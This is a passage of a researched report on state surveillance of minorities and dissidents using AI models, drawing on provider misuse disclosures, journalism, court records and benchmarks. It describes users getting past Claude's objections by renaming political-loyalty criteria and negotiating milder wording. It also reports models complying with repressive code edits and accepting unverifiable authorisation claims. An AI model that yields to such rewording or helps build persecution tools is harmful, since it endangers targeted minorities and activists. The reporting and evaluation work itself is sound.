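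OpenAI's later disclosures are mostly about propaganda. In August it banned Russian accounts that promoted a dubious think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). In October it disclosed one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian users mainly asked ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

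### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic published its own cases in September 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises the surveillance cases, which involved people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. A single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to help build a system that gathers data from the country's phone companies. Such a system could cover most phone owners, and a programmer could build it without naming the people the authorities wanted to find.

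Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes three accounts used by people working for Iranian state propaganda bodies. The users hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. They produced hostile content about the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority, and databases that named Iranian opposition figures. The description of the case doesn't mention a refusal.

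In another case, a user got around Claude's objections by rewording requests. The user, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, ran a radio station's propaganda and had Claude score its staff's articles, partly on political loyalty, and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the loyalty criteria, the user gave them neutral names and carried on. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. Naming those people could have led the security forces to act against them. Anthropic found the account after a tip from outside researchers.

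The second user built a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul. It used census data and millions of voter records to target people by race and religion in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude refused some requests and at one point identified a document as material for political defamation, but the user then negotiated milder wording and kept building.

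Persecutors don't always work for a state. A French-speaking hacker used Claude to build a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a particular political movement, and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data. Anthropic couldn't vet the hacker as a customer, because the hacker used access keys stolen from other customers. Closing those accounts would have punished the customers whose keys were stolen.

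Members of a persecuted opposition can also misuse a model. Anthropic banned users aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement after they impersonated a real activist in conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The contacts might have been punished if the Iranian authorities had been watching those conversations.

### The same requests without the group's name

Removing the group from each request shows how much a model would have lost by ignoring it.

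| Request | How it looks with no group named |
|---|---|
| Translate a protest announcement | Ordinary |
| Debug code that collects posts | Ordinary |
| Write a pitch about reporting protest plans to embassies | Alarming |
| Plan a comparison of travel bookings with police records | Routine |
| Plan a probe for ethnic, religious and political posts | Suspicious, especially for a government client |
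| Draft a polite email from an academic | Ordinary |
| List common names | Ordinary |
| Edit a report on harassing government critics | Alarming |
| Design a system to watch "key persons" | Suspicious |
| Score employees' articles for political loyalty | Alarming, until the user renames the criteria |
| Write hostile content about a religious minority | Alarming whichever minority it is |

Knowing the group's name makes a decisive difference only for the travel system. The purpose of the alarming requests is clear enough for a model to object without knowing who the targets are. Adding the name wouldn't help much with the ordinary requests, because Uyghur organisations, for example, presumably translate protest announcements far more often than Chinese security contractors do.

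None of these cases involves a request to score one anonymous post for anger, which is the hardest kind of request to judge. In the Chinese cases at least, the users had American models do the writing and programming around a surveillance tool, and planned or claimed to run the analysis on their own models. This helps providers, because a request to write a sales pitch for such a tool reveals much more about the user's purpose than a request to score a sentence in Uyghur. But refusing to score posts might then rarely affect the people the refusal was meant to stop, while the charity that relies on a commercial model would lose its scores.

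### How far to trust these reports

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are unusually notable and novel rather than typical. OpenAI calls its October cases a limited snapshot and says they looked like individuals using ChatGPT, not institutions adopting it. Neither company can count the users it missed. Many of the users they caught had told the model about their employer, client or plans, so an officer who pasted in text without such details might never appear in a report.

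The countries in these cases may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI presents its reports as part of its case for "democratic AI", and it doesn't allow access from China or Russia, so a user there has broken its rules before asking for anything. A police force in a friendly country with an approved account would look much less suspicious, so the absence of such a force from these cases is not good evidence that none has misused a model.

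Other providers' disclosures may differ, but CyberScoop reported that Google reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, that most malicious users use AI in limited ways to strengthen existing operations. Microsoft withdrew services from the Israeli military unit mentioned above after journalists reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

A ban is weak evidence about whether a tool exists. The Uyghur warning system may have remained a proposal, or engineers may have built it with a Chinese model soon afterwards. State agencies can also use other models, including minority-language models that some of them build themselves. Banned users can also return. A Bangladeshi propagandist in Anthropic's report rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

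The reports also don't count the researchers, translators or activists whose accounts the companies closed wrongly. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, but it gives no comparable figure for requests about Uyghurs or other persecuted groups. Without one, we can't tell how many legitimate users a stricter model would turn away for each persecutor it stopped.

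## State systems described by outside investigators

A government that builds its own language models, or gets them through a cloud contract, won't appear on OpenAI's list of banned accounts. Outsiders learn about its systems mainly from think tanks, journalists and lawsuits. Three of these systems are especially well documented: China has funded sentiment analysis in minority languages, Israel has used machine translation on intercepted Palestinian calls, and the United States has searched for foreign students whose political views it objects to.

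### Sentiment analysis in China's minority languages

Chinese censors already use language models to screen posts in Chinese. But the big commercial models, including DeepSeek's, worked poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. Companies had little reason to improve them because these groups are a small share of China's 1.4 billion people, with about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans. Millions of people were therefore posting in languages the censors' software couldn't handle, so the state began paying for better models.

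In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to analyse ethnic minority languages for what its name calls "Security Governance". The lab builds language models in all four languages and uses them to analyse public opinion. On its website, translated by Ryan and colleagues, the lab says that "individuals with ulterior motives" spread false information to undermine ethnic unity, and warns that the reaction can grow into "major, malicious incidents". It therefore considers monitoring necessary for national stability.

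The lab says its researchers collect posts and sort them by topic. Software converts the text, pictures, emoticons and video in each post into numbers and combines them, weighting some more heavily than others. The software also picks out keywords, writes summaries and marks the words or moments that express a sentiment. The lab wants to build all this into a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that follows trends, issues early warnings and supports decisions.

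Suppose people in a Tibetan town start complaining about the closure of a school. The platform would group their posts, detect that they were getting angrier and warn an official before anyone organised a protest. The lab describes tracking topics and trends, and doesn't mention ranking individual users by anger, which the police bureau in the earlier example wanted to do. But this gives users little protection, because Chinese social media companies have to verify their identities. Once an official knows which topic is causing trouble, the police can find out who is posting about it.

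The lab also plans to analyse posts from countries along the Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign investment and infrastructure. It describes the same system for the more than a million Uyghur speakers in Central Asia and Turkey as for people in China. The system may therefore still analyse posts by a Uyghur who has left Kashgar.

A second centre at Minzu University has received state money to track topics across Tibetan and Chinese. Kevin Zhang of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who had earlier developed public-opinion analysis that supported the crackdown in Xinjiang, said in 2021 that such systems would provide "multi-language intelligence services" for the Belt and Road.

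Ryan and colleagues have good evidence of what these researchers intend, since much of it comes from the researchers' own public statements. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the report, but that doesn't change what the lab wrote on its website. Ryan and colleagues have less evidence of actual use. They report that the government is developing such systems and in some cases already testing them, and they call their evidence "necessarily partial". They don't identify anyone the police detained because of the lab's models.

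The fear that this will happen comes from what earlier systems did. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. A policing database had flagged all of them. It had correctly recorded that one woman, "Ms. T", received four calls from a foreign number, and the authorities detained her because of those calls. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered.

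China denies persecuting Uyghurs and presents its policies in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism and extremism. Some of its work on minority languages has ordinary uses. In 2019 and 2020, a state translation bureau developed speech translation for seven minority languages, which an official praised for building bridges between ethnic groups. It would probably help a Tibetan-speaking patient at a hospital where the doctors speak only Chinese.

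Commercial models' weakness in minority languages may not last either. Ryan and colleagues mention a DeepSeek government service platform, launched in 2025 for the border city of Khorgos, that can respond in Uyghur and Kazakh. Answering a question about a permit is easier than detecting sarcasm in a video, but if general models get good enough at minority languages, the state won't need special ones.

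An American model's refusals would hardly affect a laboratory that trains its own models, though it might lose some programming help. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), a summary of the ASPI report, instead suggests acting on suppliers, through export restrictions on surveillance technology and human rights checks that focus on vendors of sentiment-analysis tools.

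### Translating intercepted Palestinian calls

An army that intercepts phone calls in Arabic needs people who understand Arabic, and it can employ only so many of them. Machine translation largely removes that limit.

In *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press article, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) cite an intelligence officer who works with the Israeli military's systems. The officer said the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and voice messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts could then search the text for a conversation between two particular people, or for someone giving directions, and compare the results with the military's own targeting systems to pinpoint a location.

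The Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI grew quickly after 7 October 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. By March 2024, usage was nearly 200 times as high as in the week before the attack, according to internal Microsoft data that reporters reviewed.

The military told the AP that AI helps it find more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and has often helped it minimise civilian casualties. It said that analysts independently examine targets with senior officers and weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. According to the health ministries in Gaza and Lebanon, more than 50,000 people had died there by February 2025. That figure doesn't show how many died because of a model's transcription or translation.

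One of the officers told the AP he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. In the AP's longer version of the article, he explained that the Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube is also the word for "payment". The software once chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed it at first. People who had been talking about money could have ended up on a target list, but the officer happened to be there and noticed the error.

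The same article describes a spreadsheet attached to several people's intelligence profiles. The spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, listed at least 1,000 students taking exams in part of Gaza. An officer said it was the only incriminating evidence he saw in those profiles.

The officer caught both errors, so they show what can go wrong but don't prove that anyone was killed. They also cast doubt on the main safeguard. The military says someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but in the first example the checker nearly let the error through. Listening to the original audio is an extra step that analysts in a hurry have a reason to skip.

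According to The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025), an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, the military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, also trained its own model to understand spoken Arabic. The agency trained the model, which is similar to ChatGPT, on large volumes of Palestinians' intercepted calls and text messages. Ordinary models learn mostly from published text, which contains little of the dialect people use on the phone. The system was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists couldn't establish whether the unit had started using it.

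Better Arabic would help the unit find people planning attacks, but it would also help with other aims. An intelligence source told the three outlets that AI let the source track human rights activists and monitor Palestinian construction in parts of the West Bank. The military describes its intelligence work as counter-terrorism, and after 7 October that can't be dismissed as a pretext. But in November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes including persecution. Israel rejects the accusations.

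Considering who is being analysed helps a model less here than it does with the Chinese travel-warning system. An officer trying to find hostages, an officer looking for a reason to arrest an activist, and a doctor trying to help a caller could all need the same translation of a phone call from Gaza.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI responded

OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with Israel's military. That can be true even if the military used its models, because the military bought access through Microsoft. OpenAI therefore had no direct customer to question or ban, unlike with the Chinese accounts it closed. Its policies prohibited customers from using its products to harm people or develop weapons, but about a year earlier it had replaced a general ban on military use with wording that allowed some national security work.

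Microsoft declined to comment for the AP's article. In May 2025 it confirmed that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. It said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used these services to target or harm people in Gaza, but that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

In August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls on Azure, mostly on servers in the Netherlands. People in the unit described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Some said the archive had helped prepare air strikes in Gaza. Others said that when the unit wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank and lacked a good reason, it looked for one in the recordings. An accurate translation is more dangerous than a bad one when used this way, because it could correctly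 show that someone had complained about the army to his brother years ago.

The Israeli military responded that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft opened a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of data storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled those services for a unit within the ministry. Smith said the company doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country, whereas Anthropic's demand in its dispute with the Pentagon covered only Americans.

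Microsoft reached this conclusion without reading the intercepted calls, because its privacy commitments to customers didn't allow it to. It reviewed its own accounts, internal documents and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself. So a provider can act on a customer's conduct without seeing what the customer sends, but in this case Microsoft needed journalists with sources inside the unit to show it where to look.

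The decision may not have reduced the surveillance much. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Google and Amazon had signed a joint $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021.

### Screening the speech of foreign students

The American case involves classifying people by whether they support terrorism or are antisemitic. In January 2025 President Trump issued two executive orders, one to protect citizens from foreigners who "espouse hateful ideology" and the other to combat antisemitism. The administration said it was deciding who may be a guest in the country, and that this had nothing to do with free speech. In March Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, in a programme called "Catch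 and Revoke".

Much more is known about how the government picked its targets in this case than in the other two, because a court made officials testify. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and other groups sued, and Judge William Young held a nine-day trial in Massachusetts. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) describes the selection process that emerged at trial.

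The investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security started with lists of suspected protesters. More than 5,000 names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it considers hostile to the United States, Israel or Jews. A group of analysts called the "Tiger Team" went through the names and wrote reports on about 200 of them. The reports repeated accusations from the website without checking them. Senior officials turned reports into letters to the State Department, which decided whether to revoke a visa or order a deportation.

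Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, co-wrote an opinion piece criticising the university president's response to student resolutions, some of them about divestment. According to the State Department memo on her case, nobody had supplied evidence that she had done anything antisemitic or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. John Armstrong, the official in charge of visas, wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved revoking her visa. The government then held her for more than six weeks. It held Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University, for more than three months.

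The harm is well documented, but the role of AI isn't. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) records the plaintiffs' allegation that Catch and Revoke used AI to flag criticism of Israel, but in AAUP's account of the trial evidence, people chose the targets with the help of a website. A model may have scanned other students' accounts, but the government didn't need one to find Öztürk.

The trial also showed that nobody had defined the categories, and a model would have had the same problem. Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office, received no definition of what counted as supporting a terrorist organisation. Armstrong had no guidance on antisemitism and relied on what he called a common understanding in society. He thought calling Israel an "apartheid state" could be grounds for deportation, although the State Department explained on its own website that criticism of Israel similar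 to criticism of other countries isn't antisemitic.

A language model asked whether a post "supports terrorists" would have answered without a definition, using whatever meaning it had picked up in training. A careful model might have asked for one, and the reply would have revealed a lot about the requester's purpose. Identifying the analysed population would have been harder. These people were targeted for their opinions and could be deported because of their immigration status, but an English sentence about divestment doesn't show whether its writer is a citizen.

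### Where the American cases stand

In September 2025 Judge Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by deliberately targeting pro-Palestinian speech to frighten others into silence. In January 2026 he set the policy aside. The government appealed and filed its latest arguments on 29 October, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026).

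A student newspaper brought a second case, *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on Young's findings of fact, which the government's lawyers agreed they didn't dispute in that case. On 28 August, the court held that two provisions of immigration law, which the government had used to revoke visas and deport people, are unconstitutional when applied to protected speech.

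These rulings limit what the government may do to people after reading their posts, but they don't settle whether it may use software to read them. Three unions are suing over that in New York, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses automated tools and AI to search for views it dislikes in the posts of foreigners who are in the country lawfully. EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) makes the broader claim that the government has monitored every visa holder and permanent resident in the United States.

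That is an allegation, but the State Department did say in August 2025 that it was reviewing all foreigners with valid visas, more than 55 million people. If the review includes their social media, officials can't read it all themselves.

The government argued that the unions had no standing to sue because they hadn't shown an injury that a court can consider. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case proceed, EFF (2026) reported. The unions' evidence of injury is mostly of things members have stopped doing. Many members who responded to the unions' questions had changed what they posted, usually by avoiding criticism of the administration, and some stayed away from rallies. One decided not to report stolen wages, according to EFF. Worried people are more likely to answer such questions, so the answers don't show how common these changes are. They do show that people can lose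 something to surveillance even if they are never arrested and the software never looks at their posts.

It is also unclear which companies' products are involved. In August 2025 Amnesty International warned that tools from two American companies, Babel Street and Palantir, could help the government monitor student protesters and migrants. Palantir told Amnesty that its product wasn't used for Catch and Revoke.

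### Harm from right answers and from wrong ones

Ms. T was detained over phone calls that did take place, and Öztürk did write her article. The Gaza students, however, had only taken an exam. A model's output can therefore hurt people by accurately revealing something a government punishes, or by containing an error the government believes.

The clearest case of the second kind predates modern language models. In 2017 a Palestinian building worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew. Unlike the errors that the AP's sources caught, this one led directly to an arrest. Israeli police held the man for several hours before they realised the mistake, and no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Facebook apologised.

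Mistranslations also hurt people when the requester means well. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that an American court had rejected an Afghan woman's asylum claim because her written statement didn't match what she had said in interviews. The tool that translated the statement had changed "I" to "we". Models translate much better now, but they still have less text to learn from in Pashto or Uyghur than in English, so speakers of those languages are more exposed to such errors.

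Transcribing speech can add errors. Mednick and colleagues report that OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, can invent passages, including violent ones. They couldn't determine whether the Israeli military used Whisper. If one transcript in 100,000 contained an invented threat, transcribing a million calls an hour would produce ten such transcripts every hour.

Whether better models would solve at least half of the problem depends on what the government wants. Suppose police screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 organise banned prayer meetings.

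| | People flagged | Organisers among them | Flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 500 | 40 | 460 |
| Better model | 120 | 90 | 30 |

These numbers are invented. If the 100 were planning bombings, the better model would be an improvement in every respect, but they only organise prayers. The better model spares 430 people who had nothing to do with the meetings but catches more than twice as many organisers, so it harms fewer people in total while making the persecution more effective. Police can also use the time they save by making fewer mistakes to screen another 10,000 people.

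If a good commercial model refuses to translate intercepted calls, the army may use a worse one, whose mistakes may harm more people. But without any usable model, the army would have to go back to human translators, who could get through only a small fraction of the calls. Refusal is therefore more likely to help when the army has no other usable model. In 2025, the alternatives for Palestinian Arabic included a model that Unit 8200 was training for its own use.

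Improving a language's tools for everyone has similar mixed effects. Better Uyghur translation helps a German court understand a refugee accurately, but it also helps the police in Kashgar understand what her cousin writes. Withholding it would certainly harm the refugee, while China's state laboratories would continue their own work.

### What investigators can't see

The three investigations relied on different kinds of access. Ryan and colleagues used public documents, which show what officials and researchers are willing to announce. The AP used internal Microsoft data and accounts from anonymous officers, and the AAUP's lawyers could question officials under oath. Sworn testimony is the strongest of these sources. It produced the names, the memos and a note in a margin, but it did not establish what part AI played in Catch and Revoke.

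Usage figures are easy to misread. The AP found that the Israeli military's use of AI rose nearly 200-fold after the attack, and the records it reviewed include heavy use of translation tools and OpenAI models. But the records don't specify which OpenAI models were used or show whether an analyst was reading about a planned ambush, a hospital's fuel supply or a wedding.

Investigators couldn't tell what difference a model made even from complete records of prompts and answers. They would need to compare similar cases handled with and without the model, and find out what the officers would have done without it. The officer who caught the "payment" error could say what the software got wrong, but he couldn't know how many errors nobody caught, and a person who survived because a translation was right would have no way of knowing that was the reason.

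Investigators also find some systems more easily than others. A laboratory that advertises its research is easier to study than a secret police unit, and American officials can be called as witnesses, but officials in Xinjiang can't. China's system seems less finished than Israel's, which may partly reflect who was willing to talk. If the unions' lawsuit in New York reaches the exchange of evidence, the government may have to disclose which software it uses and what it sets the software to look for.

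## Experiments on whether models can tell who is analysed and why

Experimenters can send a model thousands of requests, change one detail at a time and count how often the response changes. This gets them closer to an answer than investigators studying an arrest, who can't rerun it to see what would have happened if a model had refused to help.

To take account of who is being analysed, a model would need to recognise the group in the data, know whether the requester persecutes that group, and notice when a request serves the persecution. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may recognise a Uyghur name without knowing that the police are asking, or object to a plan to round up "key persons" without knowing who those people are. Experiments so far have produced good evidence on whether models recognise groups, some on whether they notice a request's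 purpose, and very little on whether they know who persecutes whom.

### Recognising a group from names

The language of a post often reveals which group is being analysed, but a spreadsheet of names may not. Political scientists have worked for years on guessing ethnicity from names because official records often omit it. Without data on ethnicity, they can't measure, for example, whether Black Americans vote less often than white Americans.

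The standard American method for estimating a voter's race starts with the census's racial breakdown of people with the voter's surname, then adjusts for where the voter lives. Suppose 60% of people with some surname are White and 40% are Black. If a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in this voter's county, the White-to-Black odds change from 60 to 40 to 60 to 120, so the voter has a two-thirds chance of being Black. The method needs detailed census tables, which most countries don't have.

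Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked language models to identify voters' ethnicity. The study used 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, split equally among people who described themselves as White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Each prompt gave a voter's full name and county and asked for one category. In Florida, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 83.8% of voters, compared with 68.2% for the standard surname method. Random guessing would be correct about 25% of the time.

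Part of this lead came from first names, which the model saw and the standard method ignores. In October, Dasanaike (2026) gave the standard method first and middle names too, and its score rose to 78.0% (*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*). Gemini's biggest remaining advantage was with Black voters. It identified 81.7% of them, compared with 67.0% for the other method. Memorised voter rolls probably don't explain the result, because models also did well on invented names and on the rolls of Alabama and South Carolina, which aren't posted publicly.

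Lebanon's voter roll records each person's religious sect, so it allows a similar test for a different sensitive attribute. The January version used 500 voters from each of seven sects, with their names in Arabic.

| Sect | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.4% | 95.6% | 64.0% |
| Shia | 86.4% | 90.4% | 76.8% |
| Maronite | 77.0% | 71.6% | 62.0% |
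| Sunni | 76.8% | 54.0% | 81.6% |
| Druze | 55.2% | 45.8% | 5.6% |
| Roman Orthodox | 45.2% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| Roman Catholic | 12.2% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| All seven | 64.3% | 54.5% | 44.5% |

Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time, so Gemini did slightly worse than chance on Roman Catholics, probably because their names overlap with those of other Christians. The October version reports accuracy of 66.5% overall and 34.2% for Greek Catholics, apparently the same community under its more usual English name.

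Caste in India shows the same pattern. In Bihar, where some surnames are well-known markers of caste, Gemini identified 97.3% of the landowners who belonged to Scheduled Castes, the official term for historically disadvantaged Dalit communities. It identified 48.0% of the Scheduled Caste village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names often lack such markers.

If a model refused to profile members of listed groups but had to recognise them from their names, it would almost always protect an Armenian in Beirut and hardly ever a Roman Catholic. This gap matters less if a persecutor relies on the same model to find people, because the model can't find those it fails to recognise. It matters a lot if the persecutor already knows who they are. The Lebanese state, for instance, has every voter's sect on file.

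Dasanaike also found that models tend to choose the largest group when names overlap. For example, they did poorly with Indigenous Costa Ricans who have Spanish names. Models presumably also tend to miss people who have assimilated or whose families changed their names to avoid trouble.

A model's confidence isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy either. GPT-4o was overconfident about Florida voters, and the probabilities it gave differed from its accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. More reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy. With its reasoning turned up, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample White, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 33%.

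These samples contain equal numbers from each group. In a real population, one group may be far smaller than the rest, so even a low error rate can mislabel many outsiders as members. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 97% of a small group's members and mislabels 3% of everyone else. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom belong to the group, it would flag 97 members and 297 other people. If police detained everyone flagged, they would hold about three outsiders for every member.

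Many models can now do this work. In the October version, 30 of the 35 models beat the standard surname method in all four states, and 11 of those 30 were open-weight. Some low scores may reflect refusals, which counted as wrong answers. These studies don't cover China, so they don't show how well models recognise Uyghur names.

### Checking for a group means identifying its members

A model that checks whether the people in a dataset belong to a vulnerable group has to make the same inference it may need to withhold. Suppose a hotel asks a model to alphabetize its guest list. If the model first checks the list for Uyghurs, it guesses every guest's ethnicity, which the hotel never asked it to do.

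The hotel won't see those guesses unless the model acts on them. But if the model sorts most lists and refuses the ones with Uyghur names, the refusals reveal which lists contain Uyghurs. A more accurate check would reveal more, and for Armenian Orthodox names, refusals could reveal almost as much as asking for each person's sect.

One solution is for the model to consider what output the requester wants. It can decline to label anyone's religion without working out what that religion is. It can also treat a request to rank named people for arrest as dangerous without knowing which group they belong to. This wouldn't reveal anyone's identity, and it would protect a Roman Catholic in Beirut as well as an Armenian.

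Refusing to label anyone would deprive researchers of a useful tool. The standard surname method often mistakes Black voters in wealthy neighbourhoods for White ones, which makes racial gaps in voting and income look smaller than they are. Dasanaike found that a language model nearly halved this bias for Black voters across three states. Someone investigating whether a bank discriminates could need the same kind of labels and might have no other way to get them.

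Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing only totals, as they usually do. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, so no names go to an outside company.

### Knowing who is asking

Most of a model's information about persecution comes from its training data, which stops at some date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives June 2026 as their knowledge cutoff. If a government began persecuting a minority in July, the models would have no information about it unless someone supplied it or let them search the news. Persecution can run its course within months, as in Rwanda, where the genocide lasted about 100 days.

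Even a model that knew everything about governments would have to work out whether the requester was connected to one, usually from only what the requester writes. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. These tests weren't about persecution, but a model also can't verify a requester's claim to be a charity.

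If a model believed nobody, it would turn away every honest charity, so believing people isn't simply a flaw. No amount of training could let a model always tell honest charities from dishonest ones by the text alone, because both can send exactly the same words. An experimenter can test how a model responds when someone claims to work for the police, but that measures its reaction to the claim, not its ability to find out whether the claim is true.

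In the areas it considers most dangerous, Anthropic instead relies on vetting customers. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards in fields such as biology, and only vetted customers can use it directly.

### Noticing a persecuting purpose

Sometimes the requester reveals what the work is for. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. The scenarios included requests to build mass surveillance systems, spread disinformation and search customer data for a company's critics. AI judges scored each response out of 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance. No model judged its own responses.

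Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every explicit request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. In one example, GPT-5.4 declined to build a face recognition system for identifying protest organisers, because it would enable repression.

At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine edits to software whose code made its repressive purpose plain. All five models made almost all of the edits. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Opus 4.6 raised a serious concern in one case but still did the work. In a rare refusal, it declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

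In these failures, the evidence was in the material the model had to read, but it usually didn't affect the response. This is a different problem from the single Uyghur post, which gives the model almost no evidence. It matters in practice because the banned Chinese users in OpenAI's reports used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool.

It is less clear how often a model should refuse such edits. Hall acknowledges that a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" may come from an ordinary public office, and that a model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless to most institutions. Critics could add that elected governments and courts should decide what officials may build. Hall answers that models should at least be able to recognise what they are working on, and that people can then decide through laws and contracts when a model should act on this.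 This seems right, since a developer can't choose a sensible rule for a situation its model doesn't detect.

Later models do better, at least on this test. Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax* reproduces the test's public leaderboard as of 20 July 2026, when it covered 20 models and used 103 scenarios kept back so that developers couldn't train on them. The table compares older and newer models from four developers.

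| Developer | Older model | Scenarios resisted | Newer model | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 25.2% | Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |

Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 each resisted 94 of the 103 scenarios (91.3%). Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted 53.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's open-weight models, resisted none. The scenarios had changed since March, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Newer models did not always score higher, as Claude Opus 4.8 resisted two fewer scenarios than Opus 4.7.

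Open weights don't by themselves explain a low score, since Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 90.3% for resistance, higher than any OpenAI model on the list. But a police bureau can choose whichever model suits it, so one capable model that almost never refuses, as DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to be, may matter more than the average score.

Some of the improvement may come from training on the test. According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Anthropic now uses the test both to train its models and to evaluate them. Hall welcomes this but wants more scenarios, and wants them kept secret. A model trained on many invented dictatorships may have learned to recognise repression in general, or only the style of the test scenarios. Testing with scenarios left out of training reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because they may resemble the ones used in training.

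The score also counts only resistance, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. It can't show whether a model would help the charity. The examples Hall describes involve dissidents, protesters and a company's critics, so a high score is only indirect evidence of how a model would respond to the persecution of an ethnic minority.

### Open cruelty and ordinary-looking surveillance

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) includes more material about minorities. Its 585 prompts cover 34 countries, 16 ethnicities and 10 religions. Some are requests for help planning internment or dividing a population along ethnic lines. One is a request for algorithms to find pregnant women in targeted populations and arrange their forced sterilisation. The researchers sent the prompts to eight models and used a classifier to check whether each response complied.

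| Model | Complied with human rights violations | Complied with surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 36% |

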